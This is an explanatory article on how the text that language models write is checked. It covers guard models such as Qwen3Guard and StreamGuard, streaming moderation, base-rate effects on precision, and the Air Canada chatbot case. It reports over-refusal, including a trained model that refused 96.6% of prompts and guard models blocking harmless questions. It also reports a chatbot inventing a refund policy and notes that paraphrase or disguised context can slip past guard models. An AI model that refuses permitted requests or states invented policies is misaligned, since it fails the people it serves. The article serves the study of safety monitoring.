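# Checking the text that language models write: harmful and fabricated output without tool use

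## How text without tools causes harm, and where it can be checked

A language model is a program that writes text one short piece at a time, choosing each piece based on statistical patterns in the text it was trained on. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, as do many customer-service chats and search summaries. Some models can also use other software to query databases, send email or make payments. A model that can only write text may still cause harm, because people believe what it writes, repeat it and act on it. For example, a parent might give a child the wrong dose of a medicine because a model suggested it, or an employer might withdraw a job offer after reading a model's false accusation against the applicant.

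Companies try to limit harm from the text that language models write by using classifiers to detect dangerous content, comparing the text with trusted documents, showing notices on the screen, and later reviewing whole conversations. All of these controls make mistakes, and how much the mistakes matter depends partly on what is wrong with the text and partly on how rare bad text is.

### Words for a reader, requests for a machine

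Suppose a customer of an online shop writes to its chatbot, "I sent the kettle back last week. What about my money?" In one setup, the model replies that the shop refunds any item returned within thirty days. This reply is generated text, which means words that a model writes for a reader, with no program executing anything as a result. In another setup, the model makes a tool call, which is a structured request that software then executes. The request contains the name of a refund function, an order number and an amount, and the shop's payment software carries it out.

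Generated text becomes part of a tool call when the model hands it to software that runs it, whatever the text looks like. A computer program that a model prints for someone to read is still only generated text. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) accordingly treats tool calls as actions, which move the environment from one state to another.

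If the shop's model misstates the refund rule, no money moves until a person relies on the statement, and the shop has some chance to correct it first. The shop may still have to honour the mistake, as an airline did after its chatbot invented a refund policy. If the model issues a wrong refund, then without a check the money is gone before anyone reads anything. But a refund is easier to test, because its order number and amount are in separate fields. A program can compare them with the shop's records and stop the payment if they don't match. Such a program is an action check, which judges a tool call before other software executes it and can block it. An output check is a program that judges generated text before or while a reader sees it, and it usually has only sentences to work with.

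Developers' products check text and tool calls separately. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls applied to models while they run, notes that OpenAI's kit for building agents has separate guardrails for input, output and tools. This separation is practical because training a model to refuse a request in words does not always make it refuse the same request as a tool call.

Text is unchecked if no person or software tests it between the model and the reader, even if the model is good and most of its answers are fine. A business can leave text unchecked simply by not adding a check. For example, OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but it checks nothing unless the business's own software calls it before or after generating an answer.

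### What can be wrong with a text

Instructions for violence are harmful whether or not they are true. A program can often recognise them from the words alone, because it only has to identify the kind of content. Guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a written policy, do this. The policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind the Qwen models, has a category for detailed instructions or advice on committing acts of violence, and it does not require the instructions to work.

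A model used as a moderator can miss harmful text that contains no slur or profanity. The benchmark *Safety-Flag* (2026) includes one such example, the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Gemma-2-9B, a small general-purpose model, flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B let it through. A reader who understands the statement needs no further facts to object to it, so the miss is a failure of the moderator.

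A classifier of harmful content cannot detect an invented dosage. Suppose two answers to a parent's question about cough syrup are identical except that one gives 5 millilitres and the other 15. Both belong to the harmless category of household medical advice, and only an outside source, such as the leaflet in the box, can settle which is wrong. If the model made the number up and stated it as fact, the number is a fabrication, often called a hallucination. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 systems that screen prompts and responses, using a test set that contained answers to people who wanted to overdose on medicine. They did not verify the doses in those answers. They explain that the task of such systems is to classify harmful intent and type of content, not to audit facts.

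A policy that covers falsehood is still difficult to apply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes a category for demonstrably untrue information about governments, historical events or public figures. To apply it, a guard model must already hold the relevant fact in some form, and it probably does not for last week's news or an obscure official. Two other kinds of check target false text more directly. A grounding check tests whether given documents support each statement in a response. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it produces each word, and may detect signs of falsehood that are absent from the text.

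Leaks of private data can be only partly checked from the text alone. Simple patterns can find many phone numbers, account numbers and passwords because these have recognisable forms. But whether a disclosure does harm depends on who reads it. A bank's chatbot may show a customer the last payments on her own account, but showing the same list to a stranger is a breach. A check therefore requires the reader's identity and rights as well as the text.

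### One answer on its way to the reader

The cough-syrup question is a useful example to follow because it is innocent but the answer is dangerous. Suppose a parent asks how much to give a three-year-old, and the model is about to invent a dose.

Training happens long before anyone asks the model a question. Developers reward the model for responses that people prefer and penalise it for others, which might have taught it to send the parent to a pharmacist. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80% in several kinds of mental-health conversation. Training adds no delay for the reader, but developers cannot use it to check the answer that the model eventually gives. Ramnauth and colleagues call its guarantees statistical, because the training examples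 cover only a small sample of possible conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows long.

A check on the prompt examines what the parent typed, either before the model answers or while it does. Microsoft's *Content filtering* explains that Azure OpenAI, the company's hosted version of OpenAI's models, runs both the prompt and the completed answer through a group of classifiers. If the parent had asked for a poison, a check on the prompt could have ended the exchange. Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, notes in its documentation that a check before the model runs slows down the requests it allows but saves time on those it blocks, since the model never starts. If the check runs alongside the model instead, it adds time only when it takes longer than the answer. Anthropic's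 *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder option, in which classifiers that detect possible spam or malware add instructions to the model's system prompt (the standing directions that precede a conversation) to steer the reply. None of these checks helps the parent, because the question is harmless and the model has not yet produced the wrong number.

Most chat products show a response as the model writes it. Streaming moderation checks the response during the writing, so that the product can stop it midway. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a version that checks every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). A longer interval means fewer checks and larger chunks. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes that customers can choose between. In synchronous mode, the software holds each chunk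 until the check has finished, which causes a short delay each time. In asynchronous mode, the software shows each chunk immediately and checks it in the background. This adds no delay, but the reader may see bad text before the software blocks the rest, and the service cannot mask private data, such as a phone number, because it has already appeared on the screen.

Half a response is also harder to judge than a whole one. An answer that ends in instructions for a weapon may open with schoolbook chemistry. StreamGuard, the system in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), estimates from the text so far how harmful the likely continuations are, so it can intervene before an explicit violation appears. Probes also suit this stage, because the model's activations are available as it writes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines probes with separate classifiers and uses a fortieth of the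 compute of its developers' baseline, a single classifier that judges the whole exchange. The parent's answer is hard to catch in time because everything before the number is ordinary advice, and the number is only a few characters long.

A check that runs before the response is displayed can use the whole question and the whole response. This is the natural place for a grounding check. If somebody has supplied the leaflet, the program can compare its dose with the one in the answer and hold the answer back if they differ. It may even correct the answer. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes a filter with two modes. In one, the filter waits for the full answer, runs all its tests, asks the model for a correction if any test fails, and tests the correction before anything reaches the user. In the other, it releases the answer sentence by sentence. The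 check itself need not take long. In the comparison by Waibl and colleagues, the five systems that were best at detecting harmful responses took between 0.13 and 1.12 seconds per response. The bigger drawback of waiting for the full answer is that the reader sees nothing until the model has finished writing. Some slower methods have a model reason at some length about whether a text breaks a policy. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, reports that OpenAI sometimes runs its own reasoning check in the background to keep the delay down.

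Showing a warning beside an answer adds no delay and doesn't require judging that particular answer. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with outside experts to test when Claude might give outdated voting information, then added a banner to its chatbot that directed users with election questions to an authoritative source. A similar warning can appear with every medical question, even when no check has found a problem. But the warning doesn't remove a wrong dose from the answer, and a parent who sees it might not call a pharmacist.

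Reviewing conversations afterwards gives the widest view of any check, but it comes too late to help the parent, who has already measured out the syrup. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which reveals misuse that looks innocent one message at a time, such as an automated influence campaign. The company can then warn the user or close the account, and use what it finds in later training. Review also suits the slow failures that concern Ramnauth and colleagues, in which a conversation drifts over many turns and no single reply would trigger a filter.

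### Why rare harm produces many false alarms

Three figures describe how well a check works. Recall is the share of bad outputs that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad. Unlike the other two, precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are bad.

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 responses, or 0.1%, are harmful. A check with 95% recall catches 950 of them and misses 50. If its false positive rate is only 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless responses. Of its 10,940 flags, 950 are correct, which is a precision of about 9%.

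With r for recall, f for the false positive rate and p for the base rate, the general formula is:

precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

When p is small, nearly everything hangs on the ratio of r to f. A perfect recall of 100% would lift precision in the example only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Lowering the false positive rate does far more:

| False positive rate | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged | Precision |
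|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.38% | 950 | 3,796 | 20% |
| 0.05% | 950 | about 500 | 66% |

The two lower rates are similar to figures from real systems. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which check both prompts and responses, raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38% and computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. *Exstill* recounts that in the company's test with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals), the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, stopping roughly 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for the successor system. These figures show that a false positive rate far below 1% is attainable, but they do not establish a precision of 66% for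 Anthropic, because the base rate of 0.1% is an assumption of the example.

Harm seems to be rare, at least in some areas. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and most responses to those messages may have been harmless. The company compares detecting such rare cases to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It adds that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives. Psychologists call the mistake of ignoring how rare a condition is the base-rate fallacy. Detection can be difficult even when the behaviour is more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict unethical behaviour, and no model combined few misses with good precision even at a base rate of 8%.

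Published error rates call for some caution for the same reason. In the comparison by Waibl and colleagues, several systems had a false positive rate of 0.0% on responses, but the test included only 300 harmless samples. A check that wrongly flags 1% of harmless text would still make no errors on 300 independent samples about one time in twenty. A perfect score on that test is therefore only weak evidence that a system's true rate is below the one that gave a precision of 9%. Recall doesn't carry over reliably from one test to another either. The leading systems in the comparison caught 94 to 96% of harmful responses, but that test was built from clear-cut requests. On *Safety-Flag*, Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

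The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after a flag. If every flag blocks an answer, 9,990 people are wrongly refused in the example with a 1% false-alarm rate. If a flag only sends the text to a second, slower check, that check has to cover 10,940 responses instead of a million. This makes a much more expensive method practical, though it still can't catch the 50 responses that the first check missed.

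Precision can be even lower when checking for fabrications, because the ratio of recall to false positive rate tends to be low. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests programs that look for invented references in scientific papers. At a base rate of 2%, twenty times that of the example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 references it flagged were genuine. Even the best tool in the test raised four or five false alarms for each invented reference it caught when the base rate was 1 to 2%.

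## Qwen3Guard: classifying harmful text before and during display

Qwen3Guard is a family of guard models that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025 for anyone to download. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a finished prompt or response and writes a verdict on it. Qwen3Guard-Stream scores a response as it appears, one token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word) at a time. Both versions come in three sizes, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the team says they support 119 languages and dialects.

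An operator can run the first version before displaying an answer and the second while the answer appears. The team published its labels, training steps and scores in unusual detail, and several research groups have since compared their own systems with Qwen3Guard.

### Where the labels come from

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a training set of more than 1.19 million examples, about 59% of them responses and the rest prompts. Language models wrote many of them. To get prompts about explosives, for example, the team gave a model a list of keywords and asked for prompts that used each one. The team also paired dangerous prompts with similarly worded harmless ones, such as questions about making a bomb and making a cake, so that the guard model wouldn't learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Harmful responses were harder to get because chat models rarely write them after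 safety training, so the team generated them with base models, which have not had that training.

Several larger Qwen models then voted on the label of each unlabelled example. The team checked the votes against a set that people had labelled, and the votes reached an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Most papers multiply F1 by 100. F1 depends on precision, which depends on how common harmful texts are, so a score from a test set in which half the texts are harmful doesn't carry over to real traffic.

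Most guard models have two labels, safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a third, controversial, for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the application. The team had few such examples, so it used disagreements between models to find more. A guard model's tolerance depends on the mix of its training data. When the team doubled the share of safe examples, the model classified more borderline cases as safe. The team therefore split its data into two halves and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and examples on which the two models disagreed were labelled controversial. The team also used a model with 32 billion parameters to help correct labelling errors.

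The "controversial" label therefore marks text on which two classifiers disagreed, and people may not disagree about the same text. Operators can still use the label by choosing a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe. A homework helper for children might use strict mode, while a tool for crime novelists might use loose mode.

### Scores on finished text

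Qwen3Guard-Gen receives instructions, the list of categories and the conversation. It writes the severity on one line and the category on another. When it classifies a response, it also writes on a third line whether the chatbot refused the request, so an operator can count refusals as well as harmful answers.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares it with earlier guard models on seven sets of English responses. Six are public collections, and the seventh, Think, is the team's own set of text from reasoning models, which write out working notes before they answer. These are the F1 scores of the 8-billion version beside those of WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Meta's Llama Guard 3:

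| Test set | Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | Qwen3Guard-Gen, loose | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 87.2 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 84.5 |
| SafeRLHF | 70.5 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 45.2 |
| BeaverTails | 86.6 | 85.5 | 84.4 | 67.9 |
| XSTest | 92.1 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 89.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 66.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 78.9 | 77.3 | 75.4 | 69.5 |
| Think | 84.0 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 72.0 |
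| Average | 83.6 | 82.4 | 79.9 | 70.7 |

The team's own average for Qwen3Guard is 83.9, because it takes the better mode for each test set. This makes little difference for responses but a large one for prompts. On ToxicChat, which consists of real prompts from a public chatbot demonstration, the loose mode scores 82.8 and the strict mode 68.9. On Aegis, the loose mode scores 76.0 and the strict mode 91.4. The team attributes these swings to the test sets, whose creators drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. That disagreement is a good reason to have a third label. Taking the better mode each time gives an average of 90.0 over seven sets of English prompts, well above the 87.0 of the best earlier guard model, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. But an operator has to choose one mode before the prompts arrive, and either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below PolyGuard.

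A similar caution applies to the results on Chinese responses, where the 8-billion-parameter version averages 87.1, about 24 points ahead of the best earlier model. One of the four test sets is the team's own collection of politically sensitive text. The earlier models score between 17.5 and 46.5 on it, perhaps because their developers' policies didn't cover such text. Without that set, the lead is still large, at about 10 points.

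Qwen3Guard's claim to support 119 languages rests mostly on the multilingual ability of the underlying Qwen3 models. The team translated its training data into 15 additional languages and tested prompts in 40 languages and responses in 17. The 4-billion-parameter version did best on the multilingual responses, averaging 78.1 against 74.0 for PolyGuard. In English, the smallest version came within two points of the largest on both prompts and responses, but on the prompts in 40 languages it fell about ten points behind, averaging 74.8 against 85.0. A business whose customers write in English could therefore check every message with a small guard model and lose little accuracy, at least on text like that in the tests. A business with customers in many countries would lose more. The team warns that paraphrase and disguised context may get past a model of any size, which benchmarks made of ordinary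 examples don't measure.

### Judging a response before it is finished

Checking an answer in fragments means the reader doesn't have to wait for the full text, but a guard model trained on whole responses then has to judge incomplete text, which its training did not include. Li, Sheng and colleagues measured the resulting drop in performance in *From Judgment to Interference* (NeurIPS 2025). They trained classifiers of three sizes on whole responses, then had them judge the text so far after every token. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, dropped from 92.75 to 78.60 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses.

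Nearly all of the loss came from false alarms. The 7-billion-parameter classifier still caught 98% of harmful responses, but it also stopped 37% of the harmless ones. A likely reason is that it classifies the response again after every token, which gives it hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm on a single answer.

Checking fragments also takes computing time, because a model such as Qwen3Guard-Gen has to reread the response from the beginning at each check. When the Qwen team simulated a check every 32 tokens, the total time rose steeply as responses grew longer. Qwen3Guard-Stream processes each new token once, so its time grows almost in proportion to the length of the response.

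To build this version, the Qwen team attached two small classifiers to the last layer of a Qwen3 model, one for the prompt and one for each token of the response. Training them required knowing at which token a response turns bad, and human annotators seldom agree on that. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an automatic procedure instead:

1. Cut a harmful response off after a given token and let several language models continue it.
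2. Have Qwen3Guard-Gen judge the completed versions. The token passes this step if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial.
3. Ask a much larger Qwen model whether the text up to that token is already unsafe, ignoring whatever might follow.
4. Take the first token that meets both conditions as the point where the response turned bad, and give every later token the same label.

The third step is there because some models continue almost any opening in a harmful way, so labels based on the continuations alone would mark harmless words as harmful. In use, Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response only when it classifies two tokens in a row as harmful, which filters out isolated errors.

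The 8-billion-parameter streaming version averages 81.1 on the English responses, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads whole texts. Both averages use the better mode for each test set. To test the streaming version's timing, the team had people mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 responses. In about 86% of them, the first token that Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged fell inside the marked sentence. In about 67% of texts that included a model's working notes, it detected the problem within the first 128 tokens.

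#### Training on partial text

The Streaming Content Monitor learns directly from unfinished responses. Li and colleagues assembled about 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses for it and labelled the words by a rough rule. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and a program then labelled the nouns, verbs, adjectives and other content words in those sentences as harmful, and words like "of" and "the" as harmless.

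During training the monitor has two parts, one that scores each token and another that scores the complete response. A penalty applies when the second part classifies a response as harmful but the first has flagged none of its tokens. This makes the scores for early words reflect how responses end. After training, the developers discard the second part, because there is no complete response to score while a chatbot is still writing.

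An operator sets how many harmful tokens the monitor must find before it stops the answer. As this number increases from one to ten, precision rises from about 84% to 98% and recall falls from about 99% to 91%. With the best setting, the 7-billion-parameter monitor reached a macro F1 of 97.45, better than the classifier of the same size that read whole responses. On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a response's tokens.

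That result comes from the monitor's own dataset, where the rule that produced the training labels also shaped the test. Only 160 of the dataset's 12,837 harmful responses followed a harmless prompt. Because the monitor also reads the prompt, it may often have had strong evidence of harm before the response began. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor handles harmless prompts that lead to harmful responses. The monitor also stopped 2.3% of harmless responses. If 0.1% of responses were harmful, as in the earlier example, only about 4% of its stops would be correct.

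#### Forecasting the rest of the response

Qwen3Guard-Stream looks for the point at which a response has become unsafe. StreamGuard, the system in *Predict, Don't React* (April 2026), estimates how harmful the response is likely to become. Its developers, at the Japanese company SB Intuitions, took partial responses and had four language models write four continuations of each. Qwen3Guard-Gen scored the 16 completed texts, and the average became the target that StreamGuard learned to predict:

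target = (score of text 1 + … + score of text 16) / 16

An opening such as "The first thing to know is" gets a low target even if the original response became harmful later, because most continuations of it are harmless. An opening that announces instructions for a weapon gets a high target before any instruction appears. With targets set this way, no one has to decide at which token the response became harmful.

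The developers compared the 8-billion version with Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size in strict mode. They tested timing on the Qwen team's 813 responses, and false alarms on harmless responses from XSTest that share words with dangerous ones:

| Measure | Qwen3Guard-Stream | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1, six sets of responses | 80.4 | 81.9 |
| Flagged by the end of the first unsafe sentence | 89.9% | 92.6% |
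| Flagged later | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Never flagged | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Harmless XSTest responses flagged | 4.6% | 4.5% |

The clearest gain is the drop in missed responses from 7.9% to 4.9%, which came without more false alarms. But the test is easier than it sounds. In 91% of the 813 responses, the first sentence is already unsafe, so the results provide little evidence about responses that become unsafe much later. A flag also counts as on time if it comes at the end of the first unsafe sentence, when the reader may already have seen most of it. StreamGuard had a further advantage in F1 because its developers trained it on material from some of the collections that supplied the test sets.

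The guard became more cautious when the developers used the highest of the 16 scores as the target instead of the mean. The share flagged on time rose to 95.1%, and false alarms on XSTest rose to 6.8%. Speed is not much of an obstacle, because the guard models that the developers timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters needs to write one token.

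Nobody appears to have run the Streaming Content Monitor and StreamGuard on the same test, so we can't tell from their scores which approach is better. StreamGuard has at least been compared with a rival on a dataset that its developers did not make. It also depends on Qwen3Guard more than the comparison suggests, because it was trained on Qwen3Guard's verdicts and probably repeats some of Qwen3Guard's mistakes.

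The Qwen team connected Qwen3Guard-Stream to a program called CARE so that a chatbot can replace a flagged passage and continue its answer. CARE keeps a buffer of 40 tokens, discards the flagged passage and has the chatbot try again up to five times. On a test made up mostly of harmful prompts, the share of safe responses from Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The retries added an average wait of 70 tokens.

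### Changing the policy or training the writer

Qwen3Guard's categories are fixed, and its operator can adjust only how it treats controversial cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025), which comes in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters, takes a written policy along with the text and reasons about whether the text breaks it. An operator who wants to allow discussion of drug use but forbid sales can edit the policy instead of training a new model. The reasoning requires extra computation, and, as *Predict, Don't React* points out, the model needs the full text, so it doesn't remove the delay in a streamed answer. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 and Google's ShieldGemma also accept the operator's criteria with each request.

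*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis made in partnership with NVIDIA, shows what such a policy looks like. The company wrote a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard with nine kinds of violation and six worked examples. It separates requests for harm from harmless mentions of a sensitive subject, such as a question about the history of terrorism. The company used the same policy on all three of its test sets, whose creators had followed their own labelling rules. The model could therefore get a low score even if it applied the policy well, because the labellers had followed different rules.

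The comparison covers 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. It includes Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard, WildGuard, OpenAI's moderation service and several guard models from NVIDIA. As the partner in the comparison, NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome, although Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently. To measure latency, Artificial Analysis sent each model 450 prompts, one at a time, and recorded the time to a complete verdict. It ran all the models on the same class of NVIDIA hardware except OpenAI's moderation service, which is available only over the internet. That service's times probably include network delay and are not strictly comparable with the rest.

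Artificial Analysis concludes that no single guard model is best. A clinical tool may need high recall even if it blocks more harmless questions, whereas a social platform may accept more misses to avoid interrupting conversations. If two models are accurate enough, the choice can depend on latency and cost. The company tested only prompts and left the response field empty, so its comparison doesn't cover checks on responses, which are more likely to delay the reader.

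#### Safe-completions

Another way to reduce harmful text is to train the model that writes the answers, as OpenAI did with safe-completions, a method it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier safety training had largely taught models either to answer in full or to refuse, depending on how dangerous the prompt looked. This works poorly for questions whose answers have both innocent and harmful uses, such as how much current it takes to light a firework. With safe-completions, OpenAI rewards the model for being as helpful as possible while keeping the answer itself within the safety policy. The model might then explain the general principle and leave out the details someone would need to do damage.

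An experiment by the Qwen team with a similar aim shows why the reward has to include helpfulness. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen3Guard-Gen supplies the reward for training Qwen3-4B. At first the reward was one point for a safe response and zero for any other. On a test of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, the trained model gave safe responses 99.7% of the time, but it did so by refusing 96.6% of the time. The team then used a separate model to score helpfulness and capped the reward at −5 for a refusal and −10 for an unsafe response. With this reward, the model refused 5.3% of the time, down from 12.9% before any of this training, and gave safe responses 86.5% of the time, up from 47.5%.

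Those figures come from responses judged by a large Qwen model. WildGuard rated 98.1% of the same responses safe, so the result depends heavily on how the judge defines safety. Depending on the judge, about 2 to 14% of the responses were still unsafe on a test designed to provoke unsafe responses. An operator who relies on training would therefore still have a use for a guard model to check the output.

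### Harmless text that guard models block

Over-blocking is easy to overlook because the people affected see only a refusal. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of them and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard 20%. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5%, partly because it was worse at finding harm. Its average F1 on six test sets that mixed harmful and harmless text was 78.1, compared with 82.8 for Qwen3Guard and 84.8 for WildGuard.

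The researchers attribute much of the over-blocking to shortcuts. A typical guard model learns to predict a one-word verdict, and during training it can often do so correctly from a suspicious phrase alone. When the researchers revealed prompts to several guard models a little at a time, the models' confidence often jumped to near certainty at a fragment such as "credit card details". Moving the phrase elsewhere in the prompt could reverse the verdict, even though the meaning was the same.

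Their own system, LLaDA-Guard (September 2026), turns the question round. It uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words, measures how well it can restore them if it assumes that the text is unsafe, and does the same on the assumption that the text is safe. The verdict depends on the difference:

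score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A score above zero means that the unsafe label explains the text better than the safe label does. When LLaDA-Guard judges a response, the prompt stays visible as context and only words in the response count towards the score. LLaDA-Guard calculates the score from three random selections of hidden words under each label. The score therefore depends on the surrounding text as well as on any single alarming phrase.

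Lek and colleagues report that LLaDA-Guard had an average F1 of 84.9, about the same as WildGuard's, and 12% false alarms on PHTest, about half of WildGuard's rate. The average gap between how confident LLaDA-Guard was and how often it was right was 0.09, against 0.14 for Qwen3Guard. A smaller gap helps an operator who wants to send only the doubtful cases to a slower check. Qwen3Guard was still slightly better at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, averaged over all possible thresholds. LLaDA-Guard's developers made this comparison themselves. LLaDA-Guard works by hiding parts of a text and restoring them, so it suits finished responses better than streamed ones.

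Better techniques can't settle what should count as harmful. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared three guard models and four filters of the kind developers use to clean training data on about 308,000 sentences from the web. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Qwen3Guard reached 0.60 with MD-Judge, a guard model from academic research, but only 0.30 with Llama Guard 3.

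The policies explain much of this. Among sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, Llama Guard 3's flags were mostly for intellectual property and privacy. Qwen3Guard's were most often for non-violent crime, politically sensitive topics and sexual content. Three-quarters of MD-Judge's were for toxicity and the way a text represents people. Two companies that use different guard models are therefore applying different rules. Some verdicts are hard to explain by any rule. For example, Qwen3Guard gave the label "controversial", in the category of unethical acts, to a sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to examine it.

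The audit also found large differences between groups of people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 44% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 57% and 42%. These rates are high because the comparison uses only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, and because it counts controversial verdicts as unsafe. The researchers also did not control for the topic of the sentences. Qwen3Guard's verdicts agreed fairly well with a blocklist of sexual words, so part of the gap may come from pornographic pages in which some groups appear more often. But if the guard model has learned to associate those groups with pornography, the effect on a reader who asks an ordinary question about gender would be much the same.

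Two students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91% of those that the guard models flagged. This figure doesn't estimate the false positive rate on chatbot answers, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and they asked whether to remove a text from a collection, not whether a chatbot should write it. But the students' reasons for keeping sentences also apply to chatbots. They most often mentioned practical information, such as the passage about warts, and after that political opinions. An operator who looks only at how much harm a guard model catches would not notice that it also removes such text.

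### False statements outside the categories

The guard models in these comparisons differ on how they treat copyright, politics and sex, but a fluent false statement usually fits none of their categories. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard has no category for falsehood, and it classes general knowledge as safe. NVIDIA's list for one of its guard models has 23 categories, including one for political misinformation and conspiracy theories and another for unauthorised advice. The advice category might flag an invented dose of cough syrup, but it would be just as likely to flag the correct dose.

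Qwen3Guard's category of unethical acts includes defamation. A guard model can probably recognise that a response accuses a named person of fraud, but the text doesn't show whether the accusation is true, so the model can't distinguish a true report of a conviction from an invented one. Streaming methods have the same weakness. StreamGuard was trained to forecast harm using Qwen3Guard's verdicts, so if Qwen3Guard rates an answer safe despite a wrong dose, StreamGuard has no basis for predicting harm.

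An operator could try to close the gap with a policy that forbids false statements about, for example, the company's refund rules. A model such as gpt-oss-safeguard would then need the refund rules as well as the policy, and it would be doing a grounding check, which compares an answer with a supplied document.

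## Invented airline policies and court citations: checking text against documents

In November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer a refund rule that contradicted the airline's published policy. The customer relied on it, lost money and won a claim against the airline. A grounding check could probably have caught the mistake, because the chatbot's answer linked to the policy.

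### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. In the part of the answer quoted in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued" by completing a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel. According to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

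Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for 794.98 Canadian dollars and, a few days later, a ticket home for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the difference on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and later sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

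Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether from a fixed page or the chatbot.

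The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. The airline relied on its tariff as well, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which required that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently gave him untrue or misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

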